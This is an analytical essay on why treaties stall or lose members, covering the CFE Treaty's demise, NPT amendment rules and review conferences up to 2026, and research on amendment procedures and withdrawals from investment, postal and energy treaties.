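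Belarus may have done more than Russia to bring about NATO's decision. While the treaty operated, NATO members had to send Belarus details of their forces, and they suspected it of passing these to Moscow. Just Security's *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE* calls this the real problem, since Russia's formal exit had changed little in practice.

### The Russian and NATO accounts

Russia maintains that it kept its side of the bargain but the West did not. It announced in 2002 that it had met the limits of the 1999 agreement, and it ratified the agreement two years later. NATO members then made their ratification depend on promises that Russia considered political and a matter between itself and two neighbours. Meanwhile, the alliance took in new members that had no limits. In its 2023 notice, Russia cited NATO enlargement, the failure to ratify and transfers of conventional arms, presumably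 to Ukraine. On the day Russia left, its foreign ministry said even formal membership in the treaty was unacceptable for Russian security, according to European Pravda's *Russia Completely Withdraws from Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023).

According to NATO, Russia had agreed to dates for withdrawing its troops from Georgia and Moldova and then missed them. The troops were there without those governments' full consent, and the 1990 treaty already prohibited stationing forces in another member of the same group without its agreement. If NATO members had ratified the updated treaty anyway, they would have endorsed a rule on host consent while Russia was breaking it.

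Both accounts contain much truth, though Russia's explanation of its final exit is weak. Russia described Finland and Sweden joining NATO as the last straw, but eight other countries outside the treaty had joined since 2004. Dunay also notes that the treaty did not forbid arms transfers as long as the recipients stayed within their limits, and that no government can promise that its parliament will ratify. But he thinks the West should perhaps have started ratification instead of imposing what he calls a "collective NATO ban" on it.

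### Was the unanimity rule to blame?

Any one of the 30 parties could block the agreement, but the Flank Document won approval under the same rule in under a year. A lower threshold would not have brought the 1999 agreement into force, because NATO members made up 19 of the 30 parties when it was signed and 22 from 2004. As long as they all refused to ratify, the remaining parties could not form even a simple majority of 16. A double majority like the one in the Montreal Protocol, with a separate vote in each group, would have failed for the same reason.

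If the agreement had bound only the states that ratified it, it would have applied to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia. Russia would have gained almost nothing from this because it wanted limits on NATO.

The requirement that every state ratify may still have helped NATO hold together. An ally that ratified alone would have angered its partners without bringing the agreement any closer to entering into force. Under a majority rule, a dozen willing allies could have joined the four eastern states that had ratified and put it into effect, but there is no sign that so many wanted to.

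The lack of a deadline probably mattered more. A government that did nothing in 1997 risked reopening a deal it had spent two years negotiating, but after 1999 inaction kept the old treaty in place, including the right to inspect Russian forces and the limits on forces on Russia's flanks. NATO members therefore lost little by waiting, while Russia had a growing reason to leave.

### The link to Georgia and Moldova

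NATO's condition is the most direct explanation, because governments cited it at the time and the timing fits. The condition produced some results, including the 2006 agreement on Russia's bases in Georgia, but meeting the rest of it depended on settling territorial conflicts, which arms control negotiators had no power to do. After the 2008 war, Russia was even less likely to leave Abkhazia, and NATO could hardly drop the condition without appearing to reward an invasion.

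In 1997 NATO dealt with the Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova by recording objections and going ahead. It could have done so again around 2002, when Russia said it had met the new weapons limits but still had troops in both countries. This would have been unpopular in Georgia and Moldova, and either could have blocked the agreement by refusing to ratify it.

Ratification also probably would not have satisfied Russia for long. According to a chronology by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and other security risks, Russia announced at the 2007 conference that it intended to renegotiate the 1999 agreement as soon as it was in force. It also wanted to remove its flank limits, which the agreement revised but kept. But that September, a senior member of Russia's parliament promised that Russia would reverse its suspension if the others ratified. It is hard to know which to believe,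 since both were bargaining positions.

### Russia's recovering strength

*The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Wilcox, 2020) traces Russian policy from 1990 to 2015. Wilcox argues that Moscow first used the treaty to ease the strain on its economy while it dismantled an army it could not afford. The treaty then failed to restrain NATO enlargement, and as Russia grew more confident, it had less use for the treaty. In his view, Russia finally abandoned the treaty because it wanted to dominate its neighbours, increasingly by military means.

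Russia's declining need for an agreement explains its choice to leave better than its complaints do. Russia objected to the flank limits in 1993, when it was weak, and spent 14 years trying to change them within the treaty. By 2007 it could do without an agreement, so the same grievances led it to suspend its participation.

Russia wanted to place its forces wherever it liked, both inside its borders and in neighbouring countries. This seems to have mattered more than the number of tanks. Higher ceilings could not have given Russia that freedom, and Georgia, Moldova and several NATO members could not have accepted it. If Wilcox is right, no version of the treaty would have satisfied both sides by then, and a faster procedure would have made little difference.

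### Loss of interest

Graef argues that the treaty was part of an effort to build a European order acceptable to everyone, including Russia, and lost its importance when that effort failed. Both sides did eventually lose interest. By 2013, Russian officials were calling the treaty outdated, and newer weapons such as drones and long-range precision missiles had made limits on tanks less useful.

But this loss of interest came too late to explain why the agreement was not ratified, and it looks more like a result of the deadlock than its cause. Russia was still pressing for entry into force in 2006 and 2007. NATO members produced a compromise package, kept applying the treaty to Russia until 2011 and negotiated for another year after most hope had gone. In May 2023, Graef observed that the other 29 parties were still putting a lot of energy into a supposedly dead treaty, as Rosa Hernández (2023)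 reports in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. They valued its data exchanges and inspections more than its ceilings.

### Could provisional application have saved it?

In June 2007, Russia requested provisional application, in which states carry out an agreement before it formally enters into force. The CFE parties had already done this twice. They applied the original treaty from 17 July 1992, almost four months before it entered into force, and parts of the Flank Document from the day they adopted it.

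In both cases governments wanted the agreement and were waiting for the remaining approvals, whereas in 2007 most governments were themselves refusing to ratify. The final articles of the Agreement on Adaptation do not provide for provisional application, so the parties would have had to agree on it separately. By agreeing to it, NATO members would have given Russia most of what it wanted from ratification while Russian troops remained in Abkhazia and Trans-Dniester.

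Provisional application would also have left Russia's other demands unmet. The Baltic states would still have needed accession terms that all the parties approved, and Russia would still have had a limit of 1,300 tanks on its redrawn flanks. Provisional application might have postponed Russia's suspension by a year or so, but it probably would not have survived the war of August 2008.

An update that took effect in stages would have had a better chance in 1999. Following the example of the Flank Document, the parties could have applied the new rules on data and inspections at once and phased in the new ceilings as Russia closed its bases. They could also have set a date to review the deal if some countries had not ratified it. Russia would then have gained something from each withdrawal, and NATO could have stopped if Russia did. NATO's 2007 package came closer to this approach, but Russia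 had already announced its suspension of the treaty. Even this plan would have stalled at the last few bases if Russia had been determined to keep them.

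## What can review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty change?

Unlike the CFE parties, who adopted an update that then stalled, the parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) have never adopted a change to its 1968 wording. They meet every five years to discuss how the treaty is working.

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties by the UN's count, which still includes North Korea. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

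### Why nobody has amended the text

The amendment procedure is in Article VIII, which the UN's disarmament office reprints in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*:

1. Any party may propose an amendment. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, as keepers of the treaty, circulate it to the others.
2. If a third of the parties ask for a conference (64 at present), the three governments must call one.
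3. A majority of all parties (96 at present) must vote for the amendment. The majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that had a seat on the IAEA's board of governors on the day the amendment went out.
4. A majority that includes all the same states must then ratify it. Even then, it binds only the parties that have ratified.

The five nuclear-weapon states normally hold five of the board's 35 seats, so up to 35 states have a veto, or slightly fewer when a country outside the treaty, such as India, is on the board. The other parties, more than 150, have no veto. Each state with a veto can block an amendment by voting against it or, later, by not ratifying it. If each of the 35 had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 50 percent.

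Ratifying an amendment would probably also be slow. Japan took six years to ratify the original treaty, Turkey 11 and Egypt 13, according to *Avoiding Amendment of the NPT* (Van Doren, 1995). Van Doren argued that the parties could clarify and supplement the treaty without changing its text.

The parties also disagree about what the treaty is for, which makes it hard to change even apart from the voting rule. *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, describes a common Western view that the NPT exists to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and that its promise of access to nuclear technology is a flaw. Many developing countries see that access, along with disarmament, as what they get in return for giving up the bomb. A proposal to tighten one part of this bargain would invite demands to reopen the rest. Even an obvious anomaly has therefore stayed in the text. India and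 Pakistan have nuclear weapons, but the 1967 cut-off means they could join only by giving them up.

Parties can still use an amendment conference to apply pressure. In 1991 the parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which also gives some states a veto over amendments, met to consider turning it into a ban on all nuclear tests. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, recalls that most of the nuclear powers thought a full ban premature, but by 1994 they were negotiating one as a separate treaty. NPT parties have never tried this tactic.

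### Five-yearly reviews

A review conference lasts four weeks. Delegates assess the previous five years in three main committees and then try to agree on a final document, which may include new commitments. They work by consensus, which in effect gives every state a veto, as *NPT Review Conference 2026* from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA points out. In that respect a final document is harder to agree than an amendment, but no parliament has to ratify it. Its commitments are political, so a later government can drop them without clearly breaking the treaty.

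The parties have agreed on a final document at four of their eleven conferences:

| Year | Final document? | Main result or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Short declaration |
| 1980 | No | Disputes over disarmament and nuclear exports |
| 1985 | Yes | Declaration that left one major disagreement open |
| 1990 | No | A ban on nuclear tests |
| 1995 | No | Separate decisions, including indefinite extension |
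| 2000 | Yes | 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Disputes that included the status of the 13 steps |
| 2010 | Yes | 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | A conference on weapons in the Middle East |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran's nuclear programme |

### The bargain of 1995

The treaty did allow a simple majority of the parties to change one thing, its duration. Article X required the parties to decide, at the end of the initial 25-year term, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Their decision would bind all parties without ratification, much like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol.

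Many non-aligned countries leaned towards shorter extensions. *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (CSSS, King's College London, 2019) explains that they expected each renewal to force concessions on disarmament. The United States and its allies campaigned for indefinite extension, and by the end of the conference 111 of the 178 parties had committed to it in writing, according to *25 years after the indefinite extension of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (InDepthNews, 2020). The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided a divisive vote by asking the parties to agree that a majority supported indefinite extension.

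The parties approved the extension as part of a package, which *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes in detail. They promised more thorough reviews, a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, talks on a ban on producing material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. They also called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Arab states had insisted on this because, once the treaty was extended indefinitely, they could no longer threaten to let it lapse over Israel's nuclear weapons.

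Kimball and Rydell present the package as a real exchange, which Indonesia and South Africa did much to shape. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of American diplomacy at the conference, instead argues that the United States outmanoeuvred most of the world's states and obtained an unconditional extension. Later events fit the second account better. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, in September 1996, but it has never entered into force. Talks on bomb material did not follow as planned, and the Middle East still has no such zone. The extension was immediate and permanent, so the states that had traded away the expiry date had little left to bargain with.

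### The promises of 2000 and 2010

At the 2000 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states negotiated privately with seven countries that wanted faster disarmament, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. They agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament but set no timetable, and the full conference then accepted their deal.

In *Grading Progress on 13 Steps Toward Disarmament*, Squassoni (2009) found that all five nuclear-weapon states had kept the promised moratorium on nuclear tests, but none had fully acted on its "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate its arsenal. One step called for preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences, but the United States left that treaty in 2002. By 2005 the United States and France did not want the review conference to mention the steps at all. Some of the steps were out of date by then, and the parties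 could revise the list only by reaching consensus again.

The 2010 action plan was longer and did little better on disarmament. *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson 2015), from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, found definite progress on only five of the 22 disarmament actions. It found progress on about half of the non-proliferation actions and on 11 of the 18 nuclear energy actions. These were easier to meet because states could fulfil many of them by continuing what they were already doing. A separate assessment, the *2015 NPT Monitoring Report* (Mukhatzhanova 2015), also found very limited progress on disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states had agreed on a standard form for reporting and on a glossary of nuclear terms, but most of what they reported was already public.

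### Three failures in a row

The 2010 conference also promised a meeting on the Middle East zone by 2012. The organisers missed the deadline, and Egypt walked out of a preparatory session in 2013. In 2015, the United States blocked consensus over a new plan for the meeting. The dispute went back to a promise that the parties had made in 1995 to secure the treaty's extension.

At the 2022 review conference, Russia alone blocked the final document because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied. The draft had 289 paragraphs (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*), but delegates treat such a document as a single package, so Russia's objection to a few passages blocked all of it.

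The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a repeat by starting early and keeping the text short. He released his first draft in the second week, whereas delegates in 2022 had waited until the last. Four revisions followed, and the passages on Iran changed repeatedly:

| Draft | Date | Length | Wording on Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 May | 91 main paragraphs | Concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and at attacks on its nuclear sites |
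| Rev. 1 | 13 May | 14 pages | Support for a diplomatic solution, and a call to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material |
| Rev. 2 | 17 May | 93 main paragraphs | Similar support for diplomacy and cooperation |
| Rev. 3 | 21 May | 45 main paragraphs | Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" |
| Rev. 4 | 22 May | 8 pages | The same sentence, in brackets to mark disagreement |

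Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on criticising Iran by name. Iran rejected this and also objected that the final draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. The draft did urge all states, in stronger terms than before, to refrain from attacking such facilities, but it did not mention Iran.

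Viet could have put the draft forward and made one of the two governments reject it in public, but he decided not to and closed the conference on 22 May without a document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the final draft, blamed Iran, and suggested that review conferences might have lost their relevance.

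### What the last draft had already lost

Even with agreement on Iran, the conference would have adopted a rather weak document. The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled over one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. By the last day, negotiators had dropped the call for urgency, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and any mention of a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February. They had also cut the statement that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

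Earlier drafts called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times and for measures to reduce the risks from AI. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that Rev. 3 replaced these calls with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. In the final round, Viet removed paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. The text kept its support for the test ban treaty, despite American attempts to delete it.

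The most practical proposal was for each nuclear-weapon state to answer questions about its disarmament record at every review conference. The last draft limited this to one review cycle and made the sessions private. On the final afternoon, the United States suggested adopting the section on better reviews separately. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused, so the parties could not even reform the review process. Elbahtimy (2026) observed in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the conference adopted the text.

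### Changing the rules outside the conferences

Governments have made more important changes outside the review conferences. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections but leaves the details to agreements between each state and the IAEA. States and the IAEA can therefore change inspections without amending the treaty.

The IAEA's standard agreement of 1971 concentrated on materials and sites that a state had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq, an NPT party, had got with a secret weapons programme. The IAEA could take some steps under its existing powers, such as collecting environmental samples at declared sites, but it needed new legal authority to look for undeclared activity across a whole country. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which requires a state to report on all its nuclear activities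 and gives inspectors access to more places.

The protocol binds only states that agree to it, so inspectors have wider powers in some countries than in others, and a government with something to hide can decline. The first draft of the 2026 document called the protocol, combined with the basic agreement, the "enhanced verification standard" for states that had accepted both. Even this went too far for some governments. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a post on the nuclear inspections blog Soldier of the Pen, compares the drafts and shows that the final version only encouraged more states to join the protocol.

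Exporting countries could move faster because they needed nobody else's consent. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters then began to meet in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They published common guidelines in 1978, and France stopped helping Pakistan and South Korea build plants that could extract plutonium. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group tightened its rules in about a year, while the Additional Protocol took six. In April 1992 it extended its controls to equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and agreed to supply countries outside the NPT only if they accepted inspections of all their nuclear material.

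The buyers had no say in the suppliers' rules, and many non-aligned countries suspected a conspiracy to deny them technology promised under the NPT. A small group can also loosen its own rules. After the United States proposed nuclear cooperation with India in 2005, many suppliers ignored the inspection requirement for India, although the NPT parties had endorsed that requirement in 1995.

### North Korea's withdrawal

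Under Article X, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found inconsistencies in its declarations. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, a day before its withdrawal would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in exchange for two power reactors.

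That deal collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea declared that it would leave the next day, because it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The other parties have never settled whether this withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Nothing suggests that an easier amendment procedure would have kept North Korea in the treaty. It did not want different limits for everyone, and the other parties could hardly have rewritten the treaty to let it build a bomb. The offer that delayed its exit for eight years was an inducement negotiated with the United States outside the treaty. The parties have since failed to agree on ways to discourage others from leaving, although Ford notes in *The Fletcher Forum* that they have had plenty of proposals.

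### Has deadlock harmed the treaty?

Failed conferences may do little damage. The number of parties rose by 17 in the five years after the successful conference of 1975 and by 19 after the failure of 1980. It rose by eight after the success of 1985 and by 37 after the failure of 1990. The end of the Cold War explains much of that last increase, but governments evidently did not base their decisions about joining on final documents. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) acknowledges that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s.

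Chatham House nevertheless thinks that the treaty is losing credibility. Elbahtimy goes further and calls the argument that the NPT can do without agreed outcomes "self-soothing", because a treaty depends on its parties' continued political support. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, also considers the recent strains new in kind.

Membership is a poor sign of this kind of decline, because a state that leaves the NPT in effect signals that it may want a bomb, which could bring sanctions or an attack. A dissatisfied government has safer options, such as refusing the Additional Protocol or cheating in secret. According to NTI, the IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements, and all except North Korea are still undisputed parties to the treaty.

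States can also work outside the review conferences. In 2012, 16 governments signed a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and by 2014 a similar statement had 155 signatures. Many of these governments negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The missing final documents are weak evidence of decline, because the nuclear-weapon states largely ignored the ones they had agreed to. The content of the 2026 draft is more worrying, because these states would not commit even to urgent talks, whereas in 1995 and 2000 they had promised specific steps. Non-nuclear states that get less from the treaty's bargain have less reason to accept the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA cannot impose on them.

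Membership alone is little evidence of why a state stays in the treaty. Iran, for example, was still a party when the review conference ended in May 2026, although the United States and Israel had attacked it in June 2025 and again from February 2026. It may have stayed because it valued the treaty, or because giving notice of withdrawal could have provoked another attack.

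## Do treaties that are easier to amend keep their members?

Treaties that are easier to amend may well keep more of their members, but nobody has yet shown this with data. The cases so far do not settle the question. Norway stayed in a whaling treaty that let it opt out of rules, but Japan left the same treaty. The NPT has lost at most one party, even though its text has never changed. Some researchers have counted how often parties amend treaties and others how often states leave them, but none of the studies below combines the two counts.

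### How often parties amend environmental treaties

The broadest evidence on amendment comes from Bélanger and Morin, in *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey published in the Leiden Journal of International Law. They read 691 environmental agreements, signed between 1857 and 2015 by three or more states, and found amendment rules in 335 of them. Many treaties have one rule for the main text and another for the annexes, so these 335 contain 491 separate procedures. All but two fit into the four families of amendment rules:

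| Family | Procedures | Share | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | 166 | 34% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | 100 | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | 193 | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | 30 | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

Treaties with amendment rules averaged 1.42 amendments, compared with 0.10 for those without. Parties to a treaty without amendment rules can still amend it under the Vienna Convention's default rules, but they rarely do.

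Parties did not always amend treaties more often when the rules looked easier on paper. A soft veto lets an amendment take effect without every party's ratification, yet parties amended these treaties even less often than those with a hard veto. Under a hard majority, no state can block a change or decline it, but parties amended these treaties on average only half as often as those with a soft majority. Bélanger and Morin point out that outvoting a state has serious drawbacks when its only way to avoid the change is to leave, especially if the others need it. Annexes also help to explain why soft-majority treaties have the highest average. More than half of the procedures that apply only to annexes use a soft majority, and parties have to update lists and quotas more often than basic duties.

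A few treaties also have a large effect on the averages. The whaling convention, whose objection procedure makes it a soft majority treaty, has had 70 amendments, according to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, which uses the same database of environmental agreements. The 193 soft majority procedures average 2.75 amendments each, for a total of at most about 530, so the convention probably accounts for more than a tenth of them.

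Yet Japan left this treaty. The survey measures amendments, not withdrawals, so a treaty can score very well even if it loses an important member. The number of amendments also doesn't show whether any of them addressed the complaint of a state that was considering leaving.

### How the survey counts the Montreal adjustments

The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are the best-known case of a majority rule that binds all parties, so it matters where they appear in these figures. Bélanger and Morin mention the protocol's annexes but do not explain how they classified its adjustments.

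The database almost certainly counts adjustments as amendments. The paper on trade provisions lists 19 amendments to the protocol between 1990 and 2018. The parties have adopted only five formal amendments, the last in 2016, and the only change in 2018 was the adjustment in Quito. Only seven meetings have adopted adjustments, so the 19 probably include a separate entry for each annex that a meeting adjusted.

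The Montreal Protocol's family is harder to determine. Under the survey's definitions, the protocol's adjustments are a hard majority procedure. But Bélanger and Morin write that only a few treaties let majorities impose important changes on all parties, and that nobody has ever amended these treaties. They probably didn't have the Montreal Protocol in mind when they wrote this, and may have classified it only by its ordinary amendments.

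The choice matters because the hard majority family is so small. Thirty procedures at an average of 1.40 amendments each come to 42 amendments at most, and the Montreal Protocol could account for nearly half of them. Without it, the family's average would fall below 1. If the protocol is counted in another family, the hard majority average leaves out the most successful example of a hard majority. Either way, 1.40 is a poor guide to how well binding adjustments work.

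### Great powers and vetoes

Bélanger and Morin also find that treaties with one dominant party are harder to change. They measure dominance as the richest party's share of the parties' combined GDP minus the share it would have if all were equally rich. If one of four parties has 60 percent of the combined GDP, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The median score is 0.30 for treaties without amendment rules and 0.23 for treaties with them. A quarter of the hard veto procedures score above 0.51, while three quarters of the procedures in each of the other families score 0.30 or less.

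Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to have a hard veto and less likely to have a hard majority. A powerful state can already get much of what it wants in an ordinary negotiation, so it gains little from a procedure that lets smaller states outvote it.

The treaties China has joined lean towards the soft majority. This may be weak evidence of what China prefers, since it has joined only 90 of the agreements, compared with an average of 174 for the other countries examined. Those it has joined are mostly large agreements, which tend to have majority rules whoever the members are.

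If the pattern holds outside environmental policy, the states whose departure would do the most damage tend to belong to the treaties that are hardest to change. Vetoes may still be worthwhile if these states would not have joined without a veto.

### Investment treaties

The best statistics on exit and renegotiation come from bilateral investment treaties. In such a treaty, two states agree to protect each other's companies when they invest abroad in the partner state, and usually to let investors sue the host government before an international tribunal. There are nearly 3,000 of these treaties, and most are similar. Both governments must agree to any change, but either can leave on its own after an initial term, usually ten years.

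Haftel and Thompson argue that governments renegotiate treaties when they learn from experience what they have signed. Of the 2,043 treaties they followed up to 2010, governments had renegotiated 177 and terminated 31. Their model predicts that states will renegotiate about 15 percent of treaties within 30 years if neither party has faced recent claims from investors, and about 25 percent if the parties have faced at least three claims in the previous three years. Claims against other countries had no such effect, so governments seem to learn mainly from being sued themselves. A change in the wealth gap between the two parties also made no difference.

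This last result fits poorly with the theory that states seek new terms when their outside options improve. *Constraints and incentives in the investment regime* (Huikuri, 2022) instead examines whether a change in relative economic size affects what a government does after investors sue it, using 2,623 treaties and data up to 2019, and finds that it does. Where the weaker state's economy had grown somewhat faster than its partner's since they signed the treaty, each extra claim against the weaker state raised the yearly chance of termination or renegotiation by about 0.2 percentage points. South Africa's economy, for example, had grown somewhat faster than Germany's between 1995, when the two signed their treaty, and 2014, when South Africa ended it. Where the weaker state had fallen slightly further behind, an extra claim made no detectable difference.

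Catching up with the stronger state made a weaker state that investors had sued slightly more likely to end the treaty on its own, but not significantly more likely to renegotiate it. Renegotiation was more common when investors had sued the stronger state, or when that state's economy was growing quickly. Weaker states seem to gain enough strength to leave before they gain enough to get better terms.

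Individual countries also varied widely around these averages. Argentina had faced 62 claims, more than any other country, but had ended none of its treaties and renegotiated only one. Ecuador ended many of its treaties between 2008 and 2010 but at first kept the one with the United States, although American investors had sued under it. Huikuri's thesis, *Withdrawing from International Regimes* (2021), argues that a government's choice between leaving and renegotiating depends partly on how much it needs the other country.

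Leaving can also be a way to renegotiate. Most investment treaties have a *sunset clause*, which protects existing investments for 5 to 20 years after one side ends the treaty. Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, which started a ten-year sunset period, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018. In *Strategized Exit*, Wu (2024) examined 473 treaties and found that host countries were more likely to terminate after rising in international rankings of business conditions. Wu interprets this as host countries using termination as leverage. The role of the sunset clause is less clear, because the working paper's abstract links the effect to long sunset periods, while its introduction reports the strongest effect for short ones.

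These results fit the idea that states leave treaties they cannot change, since a satisfied partner can refuse any new terms. But the results cannot confirm this, because nearly all investment treaties require both sides to agree to a change, so there is no group of easily amended treaties to compare them with.

### What happens after a state leaves

Research on international organisations also suggests that many exits are part of a negotiation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 198 states and 534 organisations over more than a century. In *Exit from International Organizations*, they argue that governments leave when they are dissatisfied and their preferences have diverged from those of other members, and that they often use exit to press for reform. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, organisations often respond to such demands, either when a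 member threatens to leave or after it has left, and some states that leave later return.

But leaving a treaty has drawbacks. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* records 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. In that period, states unilaterally left such treaties 572 times, or about once for every 130 ratifications. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, because one exit can prompt others.

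For each exit, Schmidt compared the treaty's remaining members with similar states outside it, counting how often each group ratified other treaties that the departing state already belonged to. Before the exit, ratifications followed similar trends in the two groups. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer of these treaties than the outside states did. An average treaty has about 25 members, which together would have made about 368 such ratifications in seven years without the exit, so the exit led to about 29 fewer.

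Outsiders hardly changed their behaviour, even though withdrawals are public. Schmidt concludes that leaving a treaty damages a state's relations with the remaining members more than its general reputation for reliability. The damage was greater after prominent withdrawals. It also spread to other subjects after exits from economic or security treaties, but not after exits from environmental or human rights treaties.

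UN records omit states that simply stop complying but include exits from unimportant treaties, so the estimated average may understate the harm an important withdrawal does to the state that leaves. Treaty members may also differ from non-members in ways the comparison does not account for. If the estimate is roughly right, a dissatisfied state has some reason to seek an amendment before withdrawing, though probably not a very strong one if it is a great power.

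### Why a simple comparison would mislead

A next step would be to combine data on amendment rules with data on exits to see which treaties lose more members, but there are few exits to work with. Schmidt's 222 cases include only 39 from environmental treaties. If these were spread across the four families in proportion to the number of procedures in each, the hard majority family would have two or three.

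A larger sample would still have a *selection problem*, because drafters do not hand out amendment rules at random. They are more likely to make a treaty easy to change if they expect trouble. Suppose that there are 200 treaties, half of them on fast-changing subjects, and that easy amendment reduces the risk of losing a member whatever the subject:

| Subject | Easy to amend | Hard to amend |
|---|---|---|
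| Fast-changing | 12 of 80 lost a member (15%) | 5 of 20 lost a member (25%) |
| Stable | 0 of 20 lost a member (0%) | 4 of 80 lost a member (5%) |
| All | 12 of 100 lost a member (12%) | 9 of 100 lost a member (9%) |

In this example, easy amendment helps keep members, but a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it drives them away.

In the surveys, environmental treaties with amendment rules have a median of 13 parties, compared with 6 for those without. The paper on trade provisions examined 647 environmental agreements and found that those with more restrictions on trade had more amendments and attracted more new members. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans may therefore partly explain why its parties changed it so often.

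Exit clauses are also more common in organisations that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity, as Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found in *Insuring the weak*, a study of international organisations created between 1945 and 2014. They argue that states which expect to be outvoted ask for a way out before they join. When the European Union expanded eastwards, for example, the new members wanted a right to leave in case future policies hurt them, and Britain later used that right. A difference in withdrawals between treaties with different voting rules could therefore be due to exit clauses.

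Exit terms can affect which states join a treaty. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used data on 619 agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods for withdrawal. If such treaties attract states that already plan to stay, their retention rates will overstate how much their rules help keep members.

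### The United States and the Universal Postal Union

Individual cases avoid some of these problems because they show what a government asked for and what it got. The Universal Postal Union (UPU), a UN agency with 192 member countries, sets the rates that postal services pay each other to deliver foreign mail. The American government complained that these rates made it too cheap to send small packages to the United States, especially from China. Members had raised the rates in 2016, but the American government still considered them too low, and the next regular congress was not due until 2020.

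On 17 October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union (UPU). The other members called an extraordinary congress in Geneva for September 2019, about three weeks before the notice ran out. They rejected the United States' preferred option, letting all countries set their own rates immediately, and then agreed on a compromise without a vote. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of foreign letters and small packages a year could start setting their own rates in July 2020, while others would move to the new system between 2021 and 2025. The United States agreed to pay the UPU $40 million over five years and took back its notice.

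The threat to withdraw got the United States a better deal, much as a similar threat had over airline liability in 1966. The 1966 solution was a private agreement among airlines, but this time the treaty body itself changed the rules. It could do so because members could call an extra congress and adopt terms with a fixed starting date. The United States could also accept the deal without a Senate vote.

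### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investment in energy and lets companies sue governments. Many European governments came to see it as an obstacle to climate policy because it protected coal, oil and gas investments. Italy left at the start of 2016. The remaining parties began talks on modernising the treaty in 2020 and settled on a revised text in June 2022.

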